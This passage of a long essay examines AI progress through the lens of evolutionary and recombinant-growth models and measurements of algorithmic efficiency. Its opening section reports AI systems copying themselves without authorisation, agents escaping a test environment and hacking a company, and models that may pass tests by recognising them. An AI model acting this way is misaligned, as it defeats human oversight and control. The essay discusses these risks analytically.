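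They also argue that imperfect control breeds resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Suppose one program in a hypothetical population of a million self-copying programs can evade removal. Each program makes ten copies per generation, and defenders delete 99 per cent of the ordinary ones. After three generations there are 1,000 ordinary programs and 1,000 evaders. After four there are 100 and 10,000, so deleting the ordinary programs has left a population made up almost entirely of evaders.

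Boudry accepts this logic but thinks the danger is conditional and not near. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the long version of a commentary that PNAS published in July, he argues that AI systems won't evolve selfish drives unless people let them reproduce unsupervised. Müller and colleagues had objected that with downloadable models, thousands of users and competitors shape what spreads, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either, and that breeders with different wishes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all lines converge on one dangerous type. He also notes that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. This comparison is weak because a chess program has no information about its makers and can act only on the board.

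In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) focus on what breeders can see. People can't read a complex model's future behaviour from its weights, so they judge it by how it acts in tests, and tests can miss rare disasters. A simple calculation supports this. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would allow 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery had also done well in tests, though its fault was common enough for people to notice at once.

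Boudry's rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, grants the point but calls it normal. Dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years, without knowing genetics. Their example answers the objection that such breeding is unworkable, but not the objection about rare failures, because a badly bred dog can bite only the people near it, while a company may run millions of copies of one model. A capable model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich had considered this possibility and found it circular as an explanation of how selfishness evolves, since a system must already have selfish aims to hide them. They acknowledge that training could produce such aims in other ways, but the resulting danger would not be Darwinian.

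Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents and regard unsupervised evolution as dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though they concede that this was not a product of evolution. A reader of Boudry's rejoinder raised an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. An escape shows that control can fail, but for evolution to occur, the escaped programs would also have to keep reproducing and pass on their differences. Even then, Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders.

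Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest making the disagreement measurable by checking each deployed system for five properties: whether it can create new copies or instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, whether it has a way to produce such changes, whether something such as revenue or engagement selects among the results, and whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots. Some agents already rewrite their own prompts and memories while they work. A yearly count of systems with all five properties would be better evidence of how near the danger is than any comparison with dogs or bacteria.

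## Does recombination make progress speed up?

A method that survives can become a part of later methods. If every new part makes many new combinations possible, invention should get faster as parts accumulate. Economists, biologists and engineers have built mathematical models of this process. In some of them invention accelerates without limit, while in others it grows steadily or slows down. Much depends on whether testing a combination takes time or resources, and on how strongly the parts affect one another.

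### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

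Suppose that the telephone rings with probability *p* while either man adds a part, and let *q* = 1 − *p*. The expected number of steps needed to add *n* parts in a row without interruption is

(*q*⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p*

If *p* is 1 per cent, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for a unit of ten. A watch takes 111 such units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,170 steps, so Hora is about 2,000 times as fast.

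Simon himself estimated the ratio at about 4,000. He assumed that each of Hora's attempts takes as long as adding five parts, which is roughly right for an interrupted attempt. But nine out of ten attempts succeed and add all ten parts, so the true average is 9.6, and using it instead of five roughly halves the ratio. Simon warned against taking the number seriously as an estimate for biology.

The advantage also depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. Stable units matter most when a project is so large that something will almost certainly go wrong before it is finished.

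Software libraries give AI researchers units of this kind. When an experiment with a new layer fails, the researcher doesn't have to rewrite the code for multiplying matrices. Similarly, developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, so if the hardware fails, they lose only the work done since the last copy.

But Hora takes as long to make his hundredth watch as his first, so stable units alone don't produce acceleration. Simon's argument about evolution comes closer to showing acceleration. If units can form side by side in many places, each level of assembly takes about the same time. Something with 100 parts then takes twice as long to form as something with ten, and something with 1,000 parts takes three times as long. The largest systems grow tenfold in each period, which is fast exponential growth at a steady rate.

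### Circuits that needed stepping stones

Simon assumed that Hora knew which units to build. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) describes a program that had to find useful units by chance. It started with one part, a logic gate called NAND, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step, the program picked up to 12 existing circuits and wired them together at random. It then compared the result with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. If the new circuit came closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or did the same job with fewer components, the program kept it as a part for later use.

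Within 250,000 steps, the program found circuits that add two 4-bit numbers, though not in every run. With a shorter list of needs chosen to help with addition, it found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. Such an adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and there are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with that many inputs and outputs. Random wiring without intermediate parts would practically never have found the right one.

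The program's success depended heavily on the list of needs. One need was a full adder, which adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. When Arthur and Polak removed it from the list, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Replacing the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size also made the program less successful. Too many needs slowed it down, and with the general list some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach a 4-bit adder.

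Simon explained the value of such partial successes with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can check only complete combinations needs, on average, 50 billion billion trials to open it. If the lock is faulty and clicks when each dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar needs an average of about 500.

AI researchers have built on intermediate inventions that were useful in their own right, and they have had ways to test parts of a design separately. Attention, for example, was already useful in recurrent translation systems before anyone built a Transformer. Researchers use ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, to check whether that component helps. This works well only if the best choice for one component doesn't depend on the others, and re-tests of published improvements suggest that in neural networks it often does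 depend on them.

Inventions in the simulation came in bursts. Progress was slow at first, but once the program had a circuit for the logical operation OR, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed.

### Counting the combinations

Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. In general, *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If a combination can contain any number of parts, each new part doubles the number of combinations, because an inventor can either include it or leave it out. Ten parts then have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, counting the empty set, and twenty have more than a million. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, points out that 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

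Most of these combinations are useless. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof responded to such calculations by asking whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream.

The essay therefore assumes that only 1 per cent of pairs work. People start with 100 ideas, test all 4,950 pairs and get 49 new ideas. In each later round, they test the pairs that the latest ideas have made possible. Over six rounds, the number of ideas rises from 100 to 149, 210, 319, 607, 1,939 and finally nearly 19,000. It grows by 49 per cent in the first round and by more than 870 per cent in the sixth.

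This acceleration depends on the success rate staying at 1 per cent. If the rate halved each time the number of ideas doubled, the number of useful pairs would grow only in proportion to the number of ideas, and growth would be no faster than exponential. The number of parts worth combining may also grow more slowly than the number of inventions, because most new technologies, as Arthur observes, never become building blocks for others.

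### A slow start and a sudden rise

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the things that people could make next from what already exists. SwiGLU, for example, entered the adjacent possible in 2017, when both gated units and the Swish function were available. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, turned this idea into a model in which every combination of existing items has a small chance of producing a new one at any moment. In their main example, a combination of *i* items produces new ones at a rate of α*ⁱ*, so larger combinations are less productive. Adding up all the combinations of *n* items gives the total number of new items per unit of time:

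(1 + α)ⁿ − 1

If α is 0.01, ten items produce about 0.1 new items per unit of time, a hundred produce 1.7, and a thousand produce about 21,000. Starting from ten items, the number of items becomes infinite after 241.73 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.26. About 195 of those units pass before the number reaches 100.

Steel and colleagues also let items disappear, as harness shops did when cars replaced carriages. They set the rate of loss at 0.01 per item, which nearly cancelled the rate of invention when there were few items. Seven of ten simulated runs exploded and three died out. Once a run reached about 100 items, it soon exploded.

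*The TAP equation* (2022), which studies an earlier version of the model, explains that growth is so fast because a larger stock allows both larger combinations and more combinations of each size. Very large combinations aren't essential to fast growth, though. When Steel and colleagues allowed at most four items per combination in their simulations, the stock still reached 5,000 after about 250 units of time.

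Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used the earlier version to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this was certain to produce a long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff. World output has roughly that shape, but this is weak evidence for the model because other processes can produce the same shape. Steel and colleagues mention one alternative, in which the rate of invention was low and constant until developments such as mass production and international travel raised it. The model also predicts ever faster growth after the takeoff, but income per person has grown at a fairly constant rate for the past hundred years, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*.

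The infinite stock is partly an artefact of the mathematics. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that versions of the model that advance in separate steps grow explosively but never reach infinity in a finite time, and that ageing effects can prevent the explosion in some cases. A more serious problem for forecasting is that the model sets no limit on how many combinations inventors can try. At 1,000 items, they would have to try enough combinations to find 21,000 new items per unit of time.

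### The cost of testing

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, added that limit. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argued that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, and much less by their ability to think of them. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, give his argument as a formula. If there are *H* new combinations to test and *R* resources for research, each combination gets *R*/*H*. Its chance of success, π, rises with the amount spent on it, so the expected number of useful new ideas is

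*H* π(*R*/*H*)

When there are few combinations, each gets plenty of resources, and having more of them produces more useful ideas. As the number of combinations *H* grows, each gets so little of the total resources *R* that its chance of success is roughly proportional to the amount spent on it, or *cR*/*H* for some constant *c*. Multiplying by *H* gives the expected number of useful ideas, about *cR*, which no longer depends on the number of combinations.

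For example, suppose that researchers divide 1,000 units of resources equally among combinations, and that a combination given *x* units has an *x*/(1 + *x*) chance of success. A hundred combinations then give about 91 useful ideas, 10,000 give 909 and a million give 999. More combinations add almost nothing after that, but doubling the resources would roughly double the number of useful ideas.

In Weitzman's model, the economy spends a constant share of its output on research. New ideas raise output, which pays for more research, and growth settles at a steady exponential rate. Growth can stop if combining ideas becomes harder over time, or rise to infinity if it becomes easier.

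For AI methods, much of *R* is experimental compute, the computing power a laboratory sets aside for tests. A laboratory with enough compute for 100 small tests could test every pair of 14 components once. Twice as much compute would be enough for 20 components, and ten times as much would be enough for 45. Libraries make each test quicker to write, but each test still requires training a model.

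More computing power may not lead to more tests, because a laboratory that trains a bigger main model may also want bigger test models. If the computing power needed for each test grows as fast as the total available for testing, the number of tests stays the same.

Researchers can get around this limit by ruling out some combinations without testing them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never came into his mind, as if his ideas had already passed a preliminary examination. A theory that correctly ruled out nine out of ten combinations before any training would help as much as a tenfold increase in the testing budget. This kind of foresight matters more as recombination produces more options to choose from.

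The economist Teng, who gives software built from reusable libraries as an example of recombination, asks whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas. If a laboratory's budget is limited, testing new arrangements of familiar parts does leave less for other work.

### When only the best version counts

Weitzman's model counts useful ideas, but a laboratory that finds a better optimiser stops using the old one. Jones therefore gives each combination a random quality and assumes that people use only the best one they have found. He draws these qualities from "thin-tailed" distributions, such as the bell curve, in which very high values are extremely rare.

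In a simple case, the chance that a combination's quality exceeds *z* is e⁻ᶻ. The best of *K* combinations then has a quality of roughly ln *K* (the natural logarithm). *N* ingredients give 2ᴺ combinations, so the best has a quality of about 0.69*N*. Going from 10 to 20 ingredients multiplies the number of combinations by 1,024 but only doubles the quality of the best one, from about 7 to about 14. If quality follows a bell curve instead, doubling the best quality takes roughly four times as many ingredients.

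The explosion in combinations thus only offsets the increasing rarity of improvements. In Jones's model, a growing number of researchers adds ingredients at a steady exponential rate, and quality also grows exponentially, so progress does not accelerate.

Even this result depends on the generous assumption that researchers learn the quality of every combination of the ingredients they have processed. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* argues that progress would slow if each evaluation used real resources. Resources can grow exponentially, but the number of combinations, 2ᴺ, grows much faster when *N* itself grows exponentially.

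Jones's model also predicts that each new idea will be only slightly better than the last, so steady growth requires more new ideas each year. An older model by Samuel Kortum assumes that very good ideas are more common, so the same number each year is enough. Jones finds that the yearly numbers of patents and academic papers have risen substantially. This supports his model, although many patents and papers have little value. For AI, we would need to know whether the gains from individual methods are shrinking as the number of methods grows.

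### Parts that affect one another

The models so far leave out the cost of fitting a new part into an existing system. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology whose components each have a cost. Changing one component affects the costs of *d* components, including its own. At each attempt, the program picks a component, draws random new costs for everything it affects, and keeps the change only if the total for that group falls. After many attempts, *t*, the cost of the whole technology falls in proportion to

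*t*^(−1/(γ*d*))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. If γ is 1 and each component affects only itself (*d* = 1), halving the cost takes twice as many attempts. If each affects five components, itself and four others (*d* = 5), it takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many. A technology that has already had 1,000 attempts would reach the next halving after 2,000 in the first case and after 32,000 in the second. The halving after that would come at 4,000 and at about a million.

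This is because a random alternative is half as likely to beat a lone component once that component's cost has halved. When five components change together, their new costs must all be low at once, so halving the cost cuts the chance by a factor of two for each component, or 32 in total.

The number of parts doesn't affect this exponent, so a large system can improve as fast in the long run as a small one if each part affects few others. If some parts affect many more parts than others do, a few that improve slowly can come to make up most of the cost. Progress then comes in large steps with long pauses between them.

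The value of *d* for an AI system probably differs a lot between its code and its behaviour. In the code, *d* can be close to 1. For example, a researcher can replace an activation function by changing one line. In the trained network, the same change can alter how every layer learns and which learning rate works best. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts affect one another only weakly, and by that definition the code is much more decomposable than the network.

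Engineers chart such dependencies for physical products, and McNerney and colleagues reproduce a chart of 13 parts of a car's brake system. Researchers could make a similar chart for a language model by changing its components one at a time and then in pairs, to see which pairs have a combined effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. With 13 components, they would have 78 pairs to test.

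The model probably exaggerates the slowdown in AI progress because it assumes that changes are blind, whereas an engineer who knows why two parts conflict can change both in the right direction at once. The model also keeps the set of components and the links between them fixed, so it describes refining a design better than replacing one. For example, when Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence, they changed which parts depended on which.

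Progress can also slow per attempt without slowing per year. If the total number of attempts doubles every year, the cost falls at a constant rate, which is 50 per cent a year when *d* is 1 and about 13 per cent a year when *d* is 5.

### More effort for the same growth

Many industries have kept up steady progress by expanding their research in this way. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, multiply two quantities to get the rate of growth:

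growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The best-known example from Bloom and colleagues is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The pace hardly changed for nearly half a century, but maintaining it eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the industry fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and that it fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies they examined.

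In the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The economy's productivity growth rate has therefore fallen by a factor of about 1.8. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so their count of "researchers" is partly an accounting measure.

These figures count against the idea that a growing stock of parts automatically makes researchers more productive, but they don't show that each researcher contributes less in absolute terms. Doubling a chip's transistors from 1 billion to 2 billion adds a million times as many as doubling them from 1,000 to 2,000, but both count as 100% growth. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. *Draft for comment*,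 an essay on their work, argues that ideas can get harder to find without causing stagnation, because effort can grow to compensate.

We therefore can't tell from a fast rate of progress in AI whether recombination is making research easier, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have also grown enormously. If the rate of progress doubled while effort grew tenfold, research productivity would have fallen by four fifths. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that the rapid expansion of chip research may have caused much of the fall in its productivity, because researchers used up the easier ideas sooner. Rapid growth in AI research could have the same effect.

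### What a forecaster can use

Several measurements would help to show which of these models fits AI best.

| What to measure | Sign of acceleration | Sign of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new combinations that work in a fair test | Stays level or rises as parts accumulate | Falls faster than the number of tests rises |
| Informative experiments per year | Rise at an increasing rate | Level off because each needs a larger model |
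| Other components that need adjusting after a change | Become fewer | Become more numerous |
| Progress per unit of research effort | Stays level or rises while effort grows | Falls faster than effort grows |

No single row is decisive. A laboratory might run ten times as many experiments and find the same number of improvements because its success rate fell to a tenth of what it was. Laboratories' internal records would be a much better source for the success rate than published papers.

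A forecaster can use the models to work out what is holding progress back. If combinations are plentiful and tests are scarce, a new component will speed up progress less than a way to test more combinations with the same resources, or a better way of choosing which ones to test. If AI systems take over much of researchers' work, people's time will limit progress less, but experiments will still need computing power. If strong interactions between components are the main obstacle, tools that let people change one component without disturbing the others should help most.

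In the models of Weitzman and Jones, progress remains steady even as the number of combinations explodes, so a large stock of parts is not by itself a reason to expect acceleration. But early data can't rule out explosive growth later. In the example where 1 per cent of pairs work, growth in the first three rounds is 49, 41 and 52 per cent, which looks like ordinary exponential growth, and the jump comes only three rounds later.

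Forecasters also can't get a date from these models, because nobody has measured α for AI methods. In the model of Steel and colleagues, the explosion comes after about 242 units of time if α is 0.01, and after about 616 if α is 0.005. An error of that size in α would shift the explosion far more than the random variation between runs would.

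## Small steps or large jumps: what the measurements show

A field can become ten times as efficient through a hundred improvements of about 2 per cent each, or through a single invention. To find out which happened in AI, we need to know how much each change contributed.

Biologists have had a similar argument about species. Darwin expected species to change slowly and fairly continuously, and he thought new forms seemed to appear suddenly because the fossil record had gaps. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that much of the suddenness was real. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, a species changes little for millions of years, and most change happens when a small, isolated population splits off and becomes a new species. If a species lasts 5 million years, a change that takes 50,000 years looks sudden in the fossil record, but that is long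 enough for thousands of generations of small changes. In 2007 Gene Hunt analysed about 250 sequences of fossil measurements and found steady change in one direction in only about 5 per cent of them. The rest were split about evenly between random wandering and hardly any change.

Spiro's counts of new architectures show some bursts, but they give a minor variant the same weight as the Transformer.

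### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Forecasters care about the size of innovations because it affects how suddenly AI might overtake people. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence depends on a small number of deep insights. He predicted that once an AI system became good enough at improving its own design, each improvement would help it find the next. He thought a single project could then go from unremarkable to far ahead of the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. He based this partly on evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet only humans went to the Moon, so he concluded that a few changes to a design can have enormous effects.

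Hanson thought that intelligence depends on a large stock of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that most innovations are small. He predicted that no single project would get far ahead, because teams copy and trade with one another. He expected the world economy to eventually double every few weeks or months, but with the acceleration spread across many organisations. In later essays he added that citations are spread about equally unevenly among papers in most research fields, which gives no reason to expect unusually large breakthroughs in AI.

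Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games and within days surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky counted this simple, powerful design as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that one board game is weak evidence about AI in general.

The debate is about both how large individual innovations are and whether AI systems will speed up their own improvement. Past measurements mainly help answer the first question.

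### Measuring a better method

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 300 units of computing power to reach a certain score and a new one needs 100, the gain is 3. For language models, the score is often the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

The simplest way to measure progress is to pick a score and see how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. The result depends heavily on the score chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every 0.67 months.

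Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted one equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens, it gives the loss as roughly

*A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

where *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. To include progress, they let the effective values of *N* and *D* grow by a fixed percentage each year, as if every model of a given size became slightly larger, and had slightly more data, the later somebody built it. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

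Ho and colleagues' estimates, extended from 2014 to 2023, imply a gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. (Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023.) Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and said they had not observed a gain that large anywhere in their data.

The steady pace is also an assumption. An equation with one rate of progress for all years produces a smooth line even if progress came in jumps. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, they found a pronounced difference only if the change came at the start of 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced. They had too little data to draw a strong conclusion from this.

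### Is the estimate too high?

Ho and colleagues' equation treats all laboratories in a given year as having equally good methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that some have better methods than others, and that laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If laboratories with better methods use less data, the equation underestimates the value of data and overestimates yearly progress. If they use more, both errors are reversed.

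Whitfill found a sign of the first problem in the value of β, which is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. If β is 0.04, doubling the data lowers that part of the loss by only 2.7 per cent, so a 2.7 per cent fall in a year looks as if methods became twice as good at using data. If β is 0.37, the same fall is equivalent to only about 8 per cent more data. On this comparison, Ho and colleagues overstated progress by a factor of about nine.

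Whitfill's factor applies to the rate of growth, so it does not simply reduce the total from 22,000 to about 2,400, as people sometimes assume. If the whole rate were nine times lower, the total gain would be only about threefold. Whitfill calls the figure a first-pass estimate because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year could appear as 16.5 or 93 per cent, depending on which laboratories used more data.

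### Taking a modern Transformer apart

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which model gets which method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights. They replaced one part at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

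| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GELU | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| RMSNorm before each operation | RMSNorm after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and most improved it by much less. Their effects also didn't multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the recurrent design that dominated before 2017. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

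A second comparison shows the interaction between components more clearly. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with an old activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. It should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Yet moving only the normalisation step back to its old position had increased the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A mixture of old and new parts can evidently do worse than a model in which all four are old.

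Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Similarly, when biologists cross two long-separated populations, the hybrids can be less fit than either parent because the two sets of genes did not evolve together.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues took the 1.33 and the 7.9 from lines fitted to many models, whereas individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9. Both of these are still below the predictions, but 2.7, unlike 1.33, is not smaller than the effect of changing the normalisation alone.

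Ablations can make a history of small steps look more productive than it was, because researchers who measure ten parts separately and multiply the results may count the same benefit several times.

### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues also used other researchers' results to estimate gains from better data, tokenisers and mixtures of experts. With these included, the total gain at small scale was 75.8-fold, about 1/290 of 22,000. They looked for the missing gains at larger scales.

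They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute, *C*:

loss − 1.9 = *kC*⁻ᵃ

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant *k* sets the height of the curve, and the exponent *a* sets how fast extra compute lowers the loss. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so halving the gap between the loss and 1.9 takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM.

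The Transformer's advantage therefore depends on the target loss. It was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at 4.4. By these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

The newer parts had little effect on the exponent, which was 0.089 for the Retro Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues treat the parts' combined gain as the same at every scale. Even a difference of 0.004 in the exponent would roughly double that gain over a million-fold increase in compute, but this doubling is far smaller than the growth in the Transformer's lead over the LSTM.

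The other change that depended on scale corrected earlier advice on how to divide a larger computing budget between a bigger model and more data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published that advice in 2020. With 100 times the compute, a laboratory following it would make its model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should each grow about tenfold, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Kaplan's group got this wrong partly because its test models were small. The mistake made little difference at first but wasted more compute as budgets grew.

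Gundlach and colleagues then extended all their estimates to the compute of a leading model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and the table gives each change's share of that sum. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent. The estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the reconstructed gain, a gap that could come from better data, changes that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate.

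### How one jump can look like steady progress

Suppose a new design is ten times as efficient as the old one at the largest scale used in its first year. Compute then quadruples every year, and each quadrupling multiplies the advantage by 1.6. Even if nobody improves the design again, its advantage grows from 10 in the first year to 16, 26, 41 and 66 in the next four. On a log scale this is a straight line rising 60 per cent a year, and it looks as if researchers were making a steady stream of discoveries.

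If the new design is the baseline, the gain is a factor of 1 every year, which means no progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of baseline also matters with real estimates. A series of ever larger Transformers with mixtures of experts improves in efficiency by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero.

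Actual compute has grown at least as fast as in the example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020.

This may explain much of the smooth trend that Ho and colleagues found. Their main equation had no separate term for the Transformer. A modified version gave it one fixed effect on the loss, worth about a 7.2-fold gain. If the Transformer's advantage kept growing with compute, the extra gain would tend to show up in both versions as part of the yearly rate of progress. Ho and colleagues had warned that their extrapolation neglected changes of this kind. A later study of models' benchmark results, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), couldn't test for such changes because its data included too few starting models of widely different sizes.

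### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 estimate extends them more than 100,000-fold, so a small error in the exponents can change the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. In the abstract they submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, they put the gain at 6,930, about twice the latest figure. But the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain at every gap tested, so their share is more reliable than the total.

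The result also relies on a single-layer LSTM. A two-layer version did worse at every size, which supports the choice. However, researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The experiments may also understate the gap, because they used passages of only 128 tokens and Transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts.

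Counting arithmetic operations leaves out some of the field's best work. FlashAttention made attention several times faster but does slightly more arithmetic, so it scores slightly worse on this measure. The study also covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and only methods up to 2023.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI article, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. He still thinks the study, which bears on his own earlier estimate, gives quite a bit of support to the idea that gains depend on scale. He doubts that scale is the full explanation, because models recently improved in a year when training compute grew little.

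### Two responses

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) accepts the main finding and takes it further. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have probably added up to less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. He treats engineering for particular chips separately because the work never ends but the gains have a ceiling. If a laboratory buys more chips and its efficiency drops from 60 to 40 per cent, engineers may work hard to get back to 60. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, while also counting the extra chips in full, would count the same gain twice.

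Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, chip-specific engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. These are guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. His factors other than hardware multiply to only about 100, whereas Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss.

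The research organisation Forethought argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) that Gundlach and colleagues, who gave mixtures of experts a fixed gain of 2, may have understated the role of scale. Two other studies estimated gains of 7 and 20, both growing with compute. Using an earlier version of the estimates, Forethought found a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, and a 155-fold gain with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Most of the 155-fold gain still came from the Transformer.

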